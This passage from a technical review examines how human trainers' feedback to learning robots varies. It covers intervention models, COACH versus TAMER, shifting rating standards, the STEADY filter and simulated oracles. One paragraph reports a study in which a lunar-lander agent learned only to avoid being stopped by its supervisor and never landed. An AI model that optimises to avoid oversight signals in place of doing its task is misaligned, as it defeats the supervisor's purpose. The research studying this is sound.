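Q_human is the value of the action the supervisor would take, and Q_robot is the average value of what the supervisor expects the robot to do. The threshold c represents the effort of stepping in. A moment without a takeover is evidence that the robot's expected behaviour was at most slightly worse than the supervisor's own. Korkmaz and Bıyık fixed the noise scale at 1 and set c by hand so that takeovers took up less than 30% of the time in their simulations. MILE matched or beat the competing methods there with 15 episodes of training,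 but the simulated supervisors followed the same formula, so these results do not test whether the formula describes people.

The simulated expert in *RLIF* (2023) intervenes with a fixed probability, such as 0.95, once the robot's action falls short of the expert's by a threshold amount. The 5% chance that it doesn't intervene acts like a lapse rate.

Better inference about a tolerant supervisor's habits would not tell an agent which of the behaviours the supervisor allows are good. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a lunar lander whose supervisor stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent that learned purely to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground and never landed. Pronovost and colleagues measure how much the true reward can differ among the policies that minimise interventions.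 Only one policy is left if the supervisor reacts to every departure from the best action, but if the supervisor reacts only to disasters, the set includes both excellent and useless policies, and silence does not distinguish between them. They propose starting from an earlier policy that already contains some knowledge of the task and penalising the agent both for interventions and for departing from that policy, so that the agent's choice among the allowed behaviours depends on the earlier policy.

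## Standards that move as the agent improves

If a trainer's threshold stays fixed, the same action earns praise equally often at the start and end of training. Knox and Stone conjectured in 2009 that trainers instead raise their standards as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by showing people the same behaviour after different histories.

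### The same route after different histories

Workers on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares. An "alright" dog avoided them by a detour that began with a step to the left. A "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided green. Participants saw examples of all three behaviours and read which one their own dog had learned in earlier training. After every step they moved a slider between −50 and +50. The negative side had labels for scolding and a mild electric shock, and the positive side had labels for praise and treats. The slider always started at the midpoint, "do nothing".

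The dog followed a script that ignored the feedback, and it made three runs to the goal. In the first two runs, one group of raters saw it perform badly, another saw it perform alright, and the last saw it perform well. In the final run, every group saw it perform alright. MacGlashan and colleagues compared how the groups rated the first step of that run.

| Dog's first two runs | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
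|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (so the dog improved) | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright (no change) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good (so the dog got worse) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The group whose dog had improved differed from each of the other two by roughly one standard deviation (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons). Those two did not differ significantly from each other. The paper does not report the number of participants or fit a threshold or noise scale to their answers.

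The evidence that ratings depend on history is stronger than the evidence that people praised the improved dog. The improved dog's ratings were significantly above zero only on a one-sided test (Z = 1.71, which would be p = 0.09 two-sided), and their mean was far below the median because some trainers still punished the step heavily. The groups had also read different descriptions of their dog, so the label "bad" may account for part of the effect.

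### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, its rule for choosing actions. V(s) is what it can expect if it follows that policy from the start, which is the average of Q over the actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each. In the threshold model, Q replaces the latent value and V replaces the threshold:

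P("good") = Φ((Q − V) / σ).

The boundary between praise and blame then sits at the value of the current policy and moves with it. An action worth 5 is 2 above the boundary when the policy is worth 3, and 1 below it when the policy is worth 6. With a noise scale of 1, the action's chance of praise falls from 98% to 16%. The table shows the advantage of this action and of two others, worth 3 and 6, as the agent learns.

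| What the agent usually does | V | Action worth 3 | Action worth 5 | Action worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | 3 | 0 | +2 | +3 |
| Takes the worst and the best equally often | 4.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Takes the best action | 6 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that such feedback reproduces three strategies that behaviour analysts teach to animal trainers. With *diminishing returns*, praise for a good action fades as the learner adopts it, as in the last column. With *differential feedback*, a larger improvement earns a larger reward, as in the first row. With *policy shaping*, the trainer rewards an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punishes it later, as happens to the action worth 5. (The learning method in Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man study has the same name but is unrelated.)

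### How COACH learns from an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), for feedback of this kind. The agent chooses action a in situation s with probability π(s, a), which depends on adjustable weights w. After feedback f, the program changes the weights by

Δw = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is a learning rate and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The division by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that frequent actions receive more updates.

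In an ordinary actor-critic method, a component called the critic estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. In COACH, the trainer does this instead. The agent's policy converges to a local optimum if the average feedback equals Q(s, a) minus any quantity that is the same for all actions in the situation, which can be the trainer's threshold. The action probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and a constant subtracted from the feedback on every action cancels out on average. COACH can therefore work with a trainer who is strict, lenient or increasingly demanding, as long as the size of the feedback reflects the distance from the threshold.

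Feedback from two buttons does not meet that last condition. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 6, the noise scale is 1 and the threshold is fixed at 3. If praise counts as +1 and punishment as −1, the actions receive average feedback of 0.95 and 1.00, which the agent can hardly tell apart. With the threshold at 5.5, halfway between them, they receive −0.38 and +0.38, a difference about 18 times as large. A trainer with two buttons therefore teaches an improving agent more by raising the threshold than by keeping it fixed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep learning, uses feedback of −1, 0 or 1 and treats it only as a guide to the direction of the update.

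Both versions need an estimate of the trainer's reaction time, set by hand. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds for a robot that acted every 33 milliseconds, and the deep version used just over a second.

### What a learner with a fixed threshold gets wrong

TAMER treats old and new feedback on an action as measurements of the same quantity. Suppose the agent usually takes the action worth 3 and tries the other two. It learns to expect +2 for the action worth 5 and +3 for the action worth 6, so it switches to the action worth 6. As this becomes a habit, the trainer praises it less. Once the agent's prediction for that action falls below +2, it goes back to the action worth 5, because it learned that action's prediction when the trainer's standards were lower. TAMER skips silent moments, so this problem occurs when the trainer gives less praise but not when the trainer stops responding.

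MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward, and it drove forward because one reward was less than TAMER had predicted. COACH cannot make this mistake, since any positive feedback strengthens the action. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. But the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback, so the results don't show how often ordinary trainers give such feedback.

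They also ran a simulation on an 8-by-5 grid, with 99 runs for each combination of algorithm and feedback. When the simulated trainer gave the exact advantage under the agent's current policy, COACH learned best. With this feedback, TAMER failed to improve within 100 attempts in 29% of runs. Q-learning, which maximises the sum of feedback over time, still did poorly at the end of 14% of runs. When the feedback depended only on the action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. The 29% may not apply to the original TAMER, because the simplified update printed in the paper adds each piece of feedback to a running total, whereas Knox and Stone's rule corrects a prediction.

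In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) describe a second simulation in which TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback. They add that TAMER should succeed in principle if it can keep up with the changing feedback, because the best action always has the highest advantage. It may choose the wrong action if it compares a fresh prediction with an outdated one.

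Shah and colleagues also found that COACH ignores the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count. Suppose one route yields 4 at once and 10 a step later, and another yields 10 at once. The first is better only if γ exceeds 0.6, but COACH acts as if γ were 1 and always prefers it. COACH can therefore settle on a poor policy if the trainer's feedback is the immediate reward of each step, or just right or wrong. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ raised to the number of steps taken so far. They prove that it converges for both types of feedback and for advantages. The proofs assume a consistent trainer, and the researchers tested E-COACH only in simulation.

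### How far the threshold moves

Two results of the dog experiment do not fit the advantage function. If a dog always takes the same detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet trainers whose dog had not changed gave a clearly negative rating (p < 0.01). The dog that got worse should have received the harshest rating, but its mean rating was slightly milder than the unchanged dog's.

An earlier experiment also suggests that the threshold moves less than the advantage function requires. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had 37 people train a dog over eight simulated days to follow a garden path to a house. The dog again followed a script, moving at random on the first two days and faultlessly on the sixth and seventh. The trainers' daily judgements of its ability had a mean correlation of 0.93 with its scripted skill, so they knew how good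 it was. Their rewards for correct steps declined from the third day on but stayed positive even when the dog was faultless and a correct step had zero advantage.

On the last day, the dog left the path and walked a six-step loop back to where it had started. The correct steps in the loop have zero advantage relative to an optimal policy and the wrong ones have negative advantage, so feedback that matched the advantage would have had a negative total. On a scale from −1 to +1 per step, the total feedback averaged +0.67. In a separate experiment, 39 other people had judged the same six steps as isolated moves by different dogs, and their total averaged +1.20. The trained dog's lower total is consistent with higher standards, though different people gave the ratings.

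A threshold that moves only part of the way would explain most of this. Let

θ = (1 − m) θ₀ + m V,

where θ₀ is a fixed standard and m, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the agent's current policy. TAMER in effect assumes that m is 0, and the advantage function sets it to 1. Suppose m is 0.5, θ₀ is 5.6, and bad, alright and good behaviour are worth 3, 5 and 6. Alright behaviour then lies 0.7 above the threshold if the dog used to be bad, 0.3 below it if the dog was already alright, and 0.8 below it if the dog used to be good. Good behaviour lies 1.7 above the threshold for a bad dog and still 0.2 above it once the dog is always good. These signs agree with the average ratings in both experiments. The numbers are only an illustration, however, since neither experiment estimated m.

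### Teaching strategy, contrast or fatigue

Several studies before 2017 found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, and MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue would have the same effect. Fatigue cannot explain their result, because every group judged the critical step after two earlier runs. Fatigue could explain part of the decline that Ho and colleagues found over eight days, because they had no comparison group whose dog failed to improve.

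Trainers may also deliberately change their feedback without changing their opinion of the action. Ho and colleagues suggest that some of their participants were trying to wean the dog off rewards. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported three further sets of experiments, in which people mostly used feedback to signal which action was right rather than as a reward for the learner to maximise. A trainer who thinks this way has little reason to repeat a signal that the learner has understood. The trainers whose dog never changed may have had a reason to be harsher, because the dog had ignored their first two rounds of feedback.

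A third possibility is that the action looks better after worse ones. According to Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, people judge a stimulus against a weighted average of what they have recently experienced, so a weight feels heavier after a series of light ones. If the trainer has watched only one agent, this average is almost the same as V, so the theory makes nearly the same predictions as the advantage function. The predictions would differ if the trainer watched two dogs in turn. Under Helson's theory, feedback on one dog would depend on what the other had just done, while a trainer who tracks each dog's policy would judge each dog by its own record.

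In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, a rating is a compromise between where the stimulus lies between the lowest and highest in the set and how it ranks among all those the person has seen. In the 2017 experiment, every group had seen bad, alright and good behaviour, so the range was the same but the ranks differed. If each participant saw one example of each behaviour and then the three runs, the alright route ranks at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the group with the bad dog, 0.5 for the group whose dog did not change and 0.3 for the group with the good dog. The theory therefore predicts that ratings fall equally from the first group to the second and from the second to the third, but only the first drop appeared.

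Psychologists also find sequential effects, in which a rating drifts towards or away from the one before it. These probably don't explain the result here, because in all three groups the rating just before the critical step was for the dog reaching the goal, and the slider returned to the middle each time.

To tell a teaching strategy from a change in perception, an experimenter could ask trainers to rate each action privately as well as send feedback to the agent. If only the feedback changes as the agent improves, the trainer is adjusting it to teach, but if the private rating changes too, the trainer's standard has moved.

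### Evidence from later work

Later frameworks list the effect as a known property of feedback, citing earlier work rather than measuring it again. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) calls it "progress-dependency", and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it "model dependency". In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) includes feedback among the things that change while an agent learns, and notes that the classical guarantee that a guiding reward can be added without changing the best policy assumes a fixed signal.

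*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) contains new data from 50 people who gave real-time feedback on agents in three tasks, including bowling and hide-and-seek. Nearly identical stretches of behaviour received very different feedback at different moments. Rising standards could produce this, but so could perceptual noise, delayed reactions or inattention, and the comparison does not separate them. To test for rising standards, an analyst would need to know which version of the agent the person was watching at each moment, and whether feedback on matched behaviour fell as the agent improved. A simpler check for unsteady standards is to have people grade the same recorded clips twice, which keeps the behaviour constant.

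## Ninety people grading the same robot clips twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, had 90 workers on Mechanical Turk grade the same robot clips twice. Half answered "good" or "bad" after each clip, and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10.

The clips showed a robot arm trying to press a green button. At each step the arm moved four or five centimetres left, right, forward, backward or down. Its control program was only partly trained, and the arm pressed the button in three of six attempts. Yu and colleagues cut these attempts into 100 three-second clips, each showing one move, and played the series twice in the same order without telling the participants. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition. Both groups took just under half an hour to grade the 200 clips, and the group that gave scores took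 about half a minute longer.

### How often people repeated their own answers

The table compares each participant's first and second answers to the same clip, averaged over the 45 people in each group. The last column shows how often two random answers would agree if the person used all the options equally often.

| Answers counted as agreeing | Observed | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good/bad, same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
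| Scores, exactly equal | 25.2% | 9% |
| Scores, at most one point apart | 58.2% | 26% |
| Scores, at most two points apart | 77.7% | 40% |

The good/bad answers were significantly more consistent than the scores when the scores had to match exactly or within one point. With a tolerance of two points, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.775). Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as good/bad answers if small mismatches don't matter.

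That conclusion depends on the tolerance and on how people use the scale. Someone who picks scores at random from 5 to 10 will land within two points of their earlier score 67% of the time. Equal percentages in the table therefore don't mean that the two kinds of answer are equally reliable.

### What the agreement implies about noise

The calculations here apply a threshold model to the averages that Yu and colleagues published. They did not fit such a model themselves.

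Suppose a person calls a certain clip "good" with probability p, and the two answers are independent draws. They agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

Agreement of 76.3% means that p(1 − p) averages 0.12, but the agreement rate cannot distinguish between three explanations for that average. Every clip could have p = 0.86, which puts it about 1.1 noise units above the threshold. Slightly more than half of the clips could always get the same answer, while the rest are coin-flips. Or a person could perceive every clip perfectly but lapse on 27% of them and answer those by coin-flip.

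The agreement rate doesn't show that the answers depend on the robot either. A person who says "good" to a random 86% of clips, without looking, would also agree with themselves 76% of the time. But most participants used high and low answers in fairly balanced proportions, so they would agree with themselves about 50% of the time if they answered at random.

If the thresholds between neighbouring scores lie one point apart and the perceptual error is normal, no single noise scale fits the scores from the two viewings. The two scores matched exactly in 25% of pairs, lay within one point of each other in 58% and lay within two in 78%. A noise scale of 1.1 points reproduces the 25% but predicts 67% within one point and 89% within two. A noise scale of 1.4 points fits the 78% but predicts only 19% exact matches. Both calculations ignore the ends of the scale. A mixture of careful and careless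 participants would produce this pattern, as would occasional lapses or thresholds that moved between the two viewings.

### Averages that moved between the sessions

Yu and colleagues call each viewing of the 100 clips a session. They counted a participant as shifted if, between sessions, the participant's average score changed by more than 0.5 points or the share of "good" answers changed by more than 5 percentage points. By this definition, 74 of the 90 participants shifted.

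| | More favourable | Less favourable | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad group | 23 | 10 | 12 |
| Score group | 25 | 16 | 4 |

Some people would cross these limits by chance. If the binary answers were independent draws with p(1 − p) = 0.12, the difference between sessions in the number of "good" answers would have a standard deviation of 4.9 clips. About a quarter of the group, or 12 people, would count as shifted, but 33 did. In the score group, only about a quarter would shift even if everyone picked scores at random, but 41 of 45 did. So independent noise around fixed standards cannot explain these results.

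Yu and colleagues also tested each participant separately and found that, after correction for multiple tests, 15 people in the good/bad group and 27 in the score group answered significantly differently in the second session. They infer that scores are more sensitive to changes in feedback. But opinions may have shifted equally in both groups and been easier to detect in the scores, which can record shifts too small to move a clip between "good" and "bad". The test they name, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also ignores that each person graded the same clips in both sessions. With that test, a person who says "good" half the time would have to change by about 14 percentage points to reach p = 0.05 before correction, compared with about 10 points in a test that pairs the two answers to each clip.

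More people became lenient (48) than strict (26). Yu and colleagues suggest that participants expected the robot to do well because the task was simple. Alternatively, participants may have started with too high a standard because they had watched a person press the button before the first clip, then lowered it once they saw what the robot could do. That would fit the idea that trainers judge an agent against its usual performance, but this experiment had no group that could test it.

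### Why a shifted average does not prove a moved threshold

A lower threshold makes "good" answers more common, but so do other changes. Suppose every clip lies one point above the threshold. If the noise scale falls from 1.5 to 1 because the person has learned where to look, the share of "good" answers rises from 75% to 84% with the same threshold. Boredom can also raise the share. If someone who says "good" half the time starts clicking "good" without looking on one clip in five, the share rises to 60%.

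The clips may also come to look better. Witthoft, Sha and colleagues (2018) report in *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* that after looking at a happy face for a while, people describe a neutral one as sad. Either the face looks different or the criterion for "sad" has moved, and both shift the response curve sideways. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* makes the same point about two-choice tasks in general, where a single response curve cannot separate a perceptual bias from a decision bias.

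Still, comparing the two sets of ratings for the repeated clips can distinguish either kind of shift from noise. For example, a participant might call 50 clips good in the first session and 60 in the second.

| | Good the second time | Bad the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Good the first time | 43 | 7 |
| Bad the first time | 17 | 33 |

With a fixed threshold, noise should change about as many answers from good to bad as from bad to good. If the threshold fell and there were no noise, answers could change only from bad to good. Here 17 answers changed from bad to good and 7 from good to bad, so there was noise and the threshold also fell. If latent values follow a normal distribution across the clips, the table implies that the threshold fell by about half a noise unit and that the impressions in the two sessions correlate at 0.75. In *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural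 images and scenes*, a study of depth perception, this correlation equals the share of the variance that comes from the stimulus. For this participant, a quarter of the variance would be noise.

Psychophysicists call this design a double pass. In *Object segmentation controls image reconstruction from natural scenes*, the second half of each 100-trial block repeated the first half in a new order. The analysis estimated the noise level from how often the yes/no answers agreed between the two halves, allowing for response bias. Kuuramo, Saarinen and Kurki (2022) used the method with a four-step rating scale in *Forgetting in visual working memory*. They fitted the scale's three criteria jointly with the weights people gave to features of the image. People's internal noise rose by 77% when they had to remember an image for 4 seconds instead of half a second.

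Yu and colleagues' data would support the same analysis, with one set of thresholds for each session and one latent value for each clip. With only a hundred pairs of answers, though, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the participant in the table, so an analyst would need to pool information across people. The clips were also shown in the same order in both sessions. If a clip looks bad because the one before it was excellent, this happens both times and counts as consistency, so the analysis would underestimate the noise. Shuffling the clips in the second session would avoid this, but they would no longer form continuous attempts.

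One could check whether the noise or the lapse rate changed by fitting a psychometric function to each person's answers in each session, using the average score the other 44 people gave a clip as its quality. A sideways shift in the curve could mean either that the person's threshold changed or that all the clips looked better. This ambiguity is harmless for a robot that only needs to know which move is best, because a uniform change leaves the ranking intact. It matters if only some clips looked different the second time, for instance because people noticed late that the gripper was too high, so the analyst should also check whether many people changed their answers on the same clips.

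With only one repeat, the data cannot show whether standards drifted slowly or jumped and then settled. Yu and colleagues avoided more repeats so that participants wouldn't notice them, and they acknowledge that half an hour is too short to reveal much about long-term change. They chose an easy task to avoid confusion about what the robot should do, so agreement on harder tasks could well be lower. The robot also did not learn from the answers, so participants had no reason to adjust their feedback to teach it.

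### Differences between people

Participants' answers differed from each other's even more than from their own earlier answers. Yu and colleagues compared each participant's answers with those of the 44 others in the same group. On average, participants in the good/bad group differed significantly from 58% of the others, and participants in the score group differed significantly from 84%.

Differences in strictness alone could produce these figures because the test, as described, compares the overall distribution of answers, not which clips received them. If one person calls 50% of the clips good and another 70%, their answers differ significantly even if the second person's 70% includes all of the first person's 50%. Two people who praise opposite halves of the clips show no difference. The comparison therefore shows that a program should not pool raw scores, but it does not measure how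 much people disagree about which moves are good.

Large differences in strictness also occur in simpler tasks. In *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, people looked for targets under two instructions, one to detect as many as possible and the other to avoid false alarms. Their average criteria ranged from −0.24 to 0.89 noise units. The gap between a person's criteria under the two instructions varied from one pair of nine-minute blocks to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

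In the third comparison, Yu and colleagues correlated the answers with three quantities that learning programs try to extract from feedback: the advantage of each move (as in COACH), its value divided by the summed value of all available moves (their stand-in for TAMER's target), and its rank among those moves (for policy shaping). They expected scores to correlate less well than good/bad answers, but found no significant difference for any of the three quantities (p = 0.81, 0.97 and 0.75). They used rank correlations, which ignore the spacing of the scores, so uneven spacing could still impair learning in a program that treats the scores as numbers. The quality of the robot's behaviour never changed, so the correlation with the advantage cannot show whether people would adjust their feedback as a robot learned.

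### Splitting the scores into two groups

Yu and colleagues designed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) that turns each score into a weighted "good" or "bad" label. They assumed that a person's scores come from two overlapping distributions, one for behaviour the person likes and one for behaviour the person doesn't.

The program splits the first 20 scores into a "good" group, above their average, and a "bad" group with the rest. It then puts each new score in whichever group leaves the two further apart, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to turn it into the other. If the new score lies within three standard deviations of both group means, the program also swaps the lowest "good" score and the highest "bad" score, unless one of them is the new score.

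The weight, which Yu and colleagues call the confidence degree, is

1 ± A + B.

A is the share of the score's group that lies between the two group means, and B is the share that lies between the score and its group's mean. The sign is plus if the score lies on the side of its group's mean away from the other group, and minus if it lies on the side toward it. Suppose the "good" group has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the "bad" group has a mean of 4. A score of 9 then gets a weight of 1.74 and a 7 gets 0.75. But a 6 gets 0.91, more than the 7, although it is closer to the "bad" group. This contradicts the purpose of the weights, so the printed formula may contain a sign error.

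Yu and colleagues tested the filter by training 225 TAMER agents, one for each of 45 people under each of five treatments of the feedback. Each agent trained on every answer once and then ran ten times on the real robot. The return, the sum of the task's own rewards, could range from −50 to 14.

| Treatment | Average return compared with STEADY |
|---|---|
| Good/bad answers from the other group | 4.22 lower |
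| Scores minus 5 | 5.12 lower |
| Scores above 5 count as good, the rest as bad | 4.99 lower |
| Scores above the mean of a 20-score window count as good, the rest as bad | 6.07 lower |

All four differences were significant (p < 0.0003). The gain over good/bad answers is about 7% of the possible range. Without STEADY, the scores did slightly worse than the good/bad answers, so the richer scale helped only after processing.

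The experiment does not show which part of STEADY helped, because STEADY both replaces the fixed boundary at 5 with one drawn from the person's own scores and adds weights. Training an agent on STEADY's labels without the weights would have separated the two effects. The sliding window performed poorly. It covers 20 scores, little more than one attempt at the button, so if the whole attempt went well, about half of the good moves fall below the window's mean and count as bad. Following a person's standards too closely erases real differences between good and bad runs.

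### Estimating the thresholds instead

STEADY in effect places one threshold on the score scale. An ordinal model would estimate ten thresholds for each person, along with a noise scale, and one latent value for each clip, shared across participants. For the score group, that means fitting about 600 parameters to 9,000 scores. Such a model can account for uneven steps, a difficulty Yu and colleagues raise, as when a person's step from 5 to 7 means more than their step from 3 to 5. Standardising each person's scores would correct their average and spread but not these uneven steps.

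The ordinal model can also classify all the behaviour as good. STEADY always forms two groups, so it will label a skilled robot's less impressive good moves as bad. That may help if the person has raised their standards as the robot improved, but not if they are satisfied.

STEADY has the advantage of needing only the stream of scores, whereas an ordinal model also needs information about which scores refer to the same or similar behaviour. The 100 shared clips provide that information, but a robot that learns from one person at home rarely repeats a situation exactly and would need a reward model to link similar ones. Yu and colleagues did not compare STEADY with an ordinal model, although their data would allow it.

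### Changing the question or the comparison

In later work from the same laboratory, *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked some people how good a robot's behaviour was, from 0 to 100, and others how much of the task was complete. The progress question has two fixed reference points, the start and finish of the task. When a robot making tea dropped the cup at the beginning and failed, the progress estimates had an average standard deviation of 15.6 across people, compared with 28.3 for the quality scores. In two of the four flawed demonstrations, the difference was not quite significant. Progress has a more factual answer than quality, but it misses some faults. When the robot dropped the cup onto the table but still finished the task, progress ended at 89 and the quality score at 63. Yu, Fang and colleagues did not repeat any clips to measure how consistent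 each person was.

*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) keeps the quality score but shows people four earlier recordings alongside the scores they gave, and lets them revise those scores. This could keep their thresholds stable. The trial with real users involved two people and a simulated button task, and it tested how well the agent learned, not whether the scores became more consistent.

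*Pref-GUIDE* allows for moving standards by comparing only scores given close together. It turns ten consecutive judgements, covering five seconds, into 45 pairwise comparisons. A threshold that moves slowly is almost the same for both members of a pair, so it cancels out. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, the program treats the behaviours as equally good. The window and this indifference interval are set by hand and the same for everyone. Agents learned less well without either of them.

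On a scale from 0 to 10, 5% is half a point, but three quarters of the repeated scores in the button study differed by at least a full point. Those scores were about 15 minutes apart, and noise within five seconds may be smaller, but an interval fitted to each person's repeated answers would be easier to justify. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the comparisons trained better agents than direct prediction of the scores in all three tasks. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than direct prediction in one task, a search for treasure. Comparing nearby scores removes slow changes in strictness but doesn't correct careless answers.

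## Strictness, bias and accuracy measured in 22 robot trainers

Researchers can't recruit 90 people every time they change a learning program, so they often test it first on a simulated trainer, called an oracle. Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, reviewed 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback and found that 13 used an oracle. Every oracle came from a hand-written rule or a fully trained agent, and most answered instantly and without mistakes. Huang and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Yu, proposed five parameters to make an oracle more like a person, and measured them in people who judged a real robot arm.

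### Five parameters

The trainer presses one button for praise and another for punishment. An action's feedback is +1 if most presses between its start and one second after its end were praise, −1 if most were punishment, and 0 if there was a tie or no presses. A fully trained agent supplies the best action for each situation, and the other actions are ranked from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since Huang and colleagues did not fit a threshold model.

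| Parameter | How Huang and colleagues calculate it | Nearest counterpart in the threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of actions with feedback of +1 or −1 | Share of impressions outside the silent zone |
| Delay | Mean time from the start of the latest action to the press | None |
| Accuracy | Share of all actions with correct feedback, meaning praise for the best action and punishment for any other | Sensitivity, threshold and silence combined |
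| Strictness | Half the sum of the mean rank of praised actions and the mean of one minus the rank of punished actions | Mostly sensitivity |
| Bias | ½ + ½ × (share of actions praised − share of actions that were the best) | Mostly the threshold |

### The robot-catching task

The arm held a plastic cup and had to catch a small stationary robot by putting the cup down over it. It could move in four directions or attempt the catch. A successful catch was worth +100, a failed one −100, and each step −1. Most actions took 1.2 seconds.

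Huang and colleagues recruited 24 people on a university campus and excluded two who had not followed the instructions. After ten minutes of practice, each person spent 20 minutes judging ten attempts by the robot. Each attempt was one of five recorded sequences, so the robot was not learning from their answers.

About half of the 22 participants gave no feedback on some actions, and all needed time to react. About 90% had a slight positive bias, and most strictness values were between 0.5 and 0.7. Huang and colleagues conclude that people are generally more lenient than a perfect oracle, perhaps because they see several ways to do the task or want to be kind to the robot.

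### What the strictness formula measures

Huang and colleagues describe strictness as the average minimum rank an action must reach, with values near 1 for a very strict trainer. Their formula measures something else, because it can give a strict trainer and a lenient one the same score. If the robot takes each of its five actions equally often, the ranks from worst to best are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For a trainer who praises only the best action, the praised actions have a mean rank of 1 and the punished ones a mean rank of 0.375, so strictness is half of 1 + (1 − 0.375), or 0.81. For a trainer who praises everything except the worst action, the two means are 0.625 and 0, so strictness is half of 0.625 + (1 − 0), also 0.81.

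Rearranging the formula shows why:

strictness = ½ × (1 + mean rank of praised actions − mean rank of punished actions).

Raising the threshold by one action raises both means by 0.125, so the gap between them does not change. The gap shrinks when the trainer confuses good and bad actions. In the next table, neighbouring actions differ by one unit in latent value. The strict trainer's threshold is halfway between the best and second-best actions, and the lenient trainer's is halfway between the worst and second-worst.

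| Noise scale | Strict trainer praises | Lenient trainer praises | Strictness score of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 21% | 79% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 36% | 64% | 0.60 |

Trainers who press at random score 0.5, so the observed range of 0.5 to 0.7 could come from strict or lenient trainers whose feedback is quite noisy.

Real robots take some actions more often than others, which makes the threshold affect the score, but not in a consistent direction. If the robot takes the best action 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the trainer who praises only the best action still scores 0.81, while the one who praises all but the worst scores 0.92, so the lenient trainer appears stricter. If the robot takes the worst action 60% of the time, the two scores swap. A score of 1 is possible only if every action that receives feedback is either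 the best or the worst.

The timing rule may also have lowered the scores. A press within a second after an action ends counts for that action, and also for the next one if it has begun. Unless the robot paused between actions, a person who promptly praised one action and promptly punished the next would produce a tie on the first. Such overlaps blur the difference between praised and punished actions even when the person sees it clearly.

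### Leniency in the other two scores

The bias score rises as the threshold falls. The table shows hypothetical trainers who watch the same robot, which again takes each of five actions equally often.

| Trainer | Strictness | Bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises only the best action | 0.81 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Praises the best two | 0.81 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Praises the best three | 0.81 | 0.70 | 60% |
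| Praises all but the worst | 0.81 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Answers every action by coin flip | 0.50 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Praises only the best, but is silent half the time | 0.81 | 0.45 | 50% |

Accuracy cannot distinguish a trainer who needs clearer instructions from one who isn't watching. The fourth trainer perceives every action perfectly but is less accurate than someone flipping a coin. Because silence counts as an error, the last trainer is only as accurate as the coin-flipper, even though the feedback they give is never wrong.

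A bias above 0.5 means the trainer praised more actions than the oracle would have, so at least some praise went to actions the oracle labels wrong. A low threshold would explain this, as would noise if the robot seldom takes the best action. The oracle may also be too narrow. If the target lies ahead and to the left, moving forward and moving left may be equally good, but the oracle counts only one of them as best. Cederborg and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulated Pac-Man teacher.

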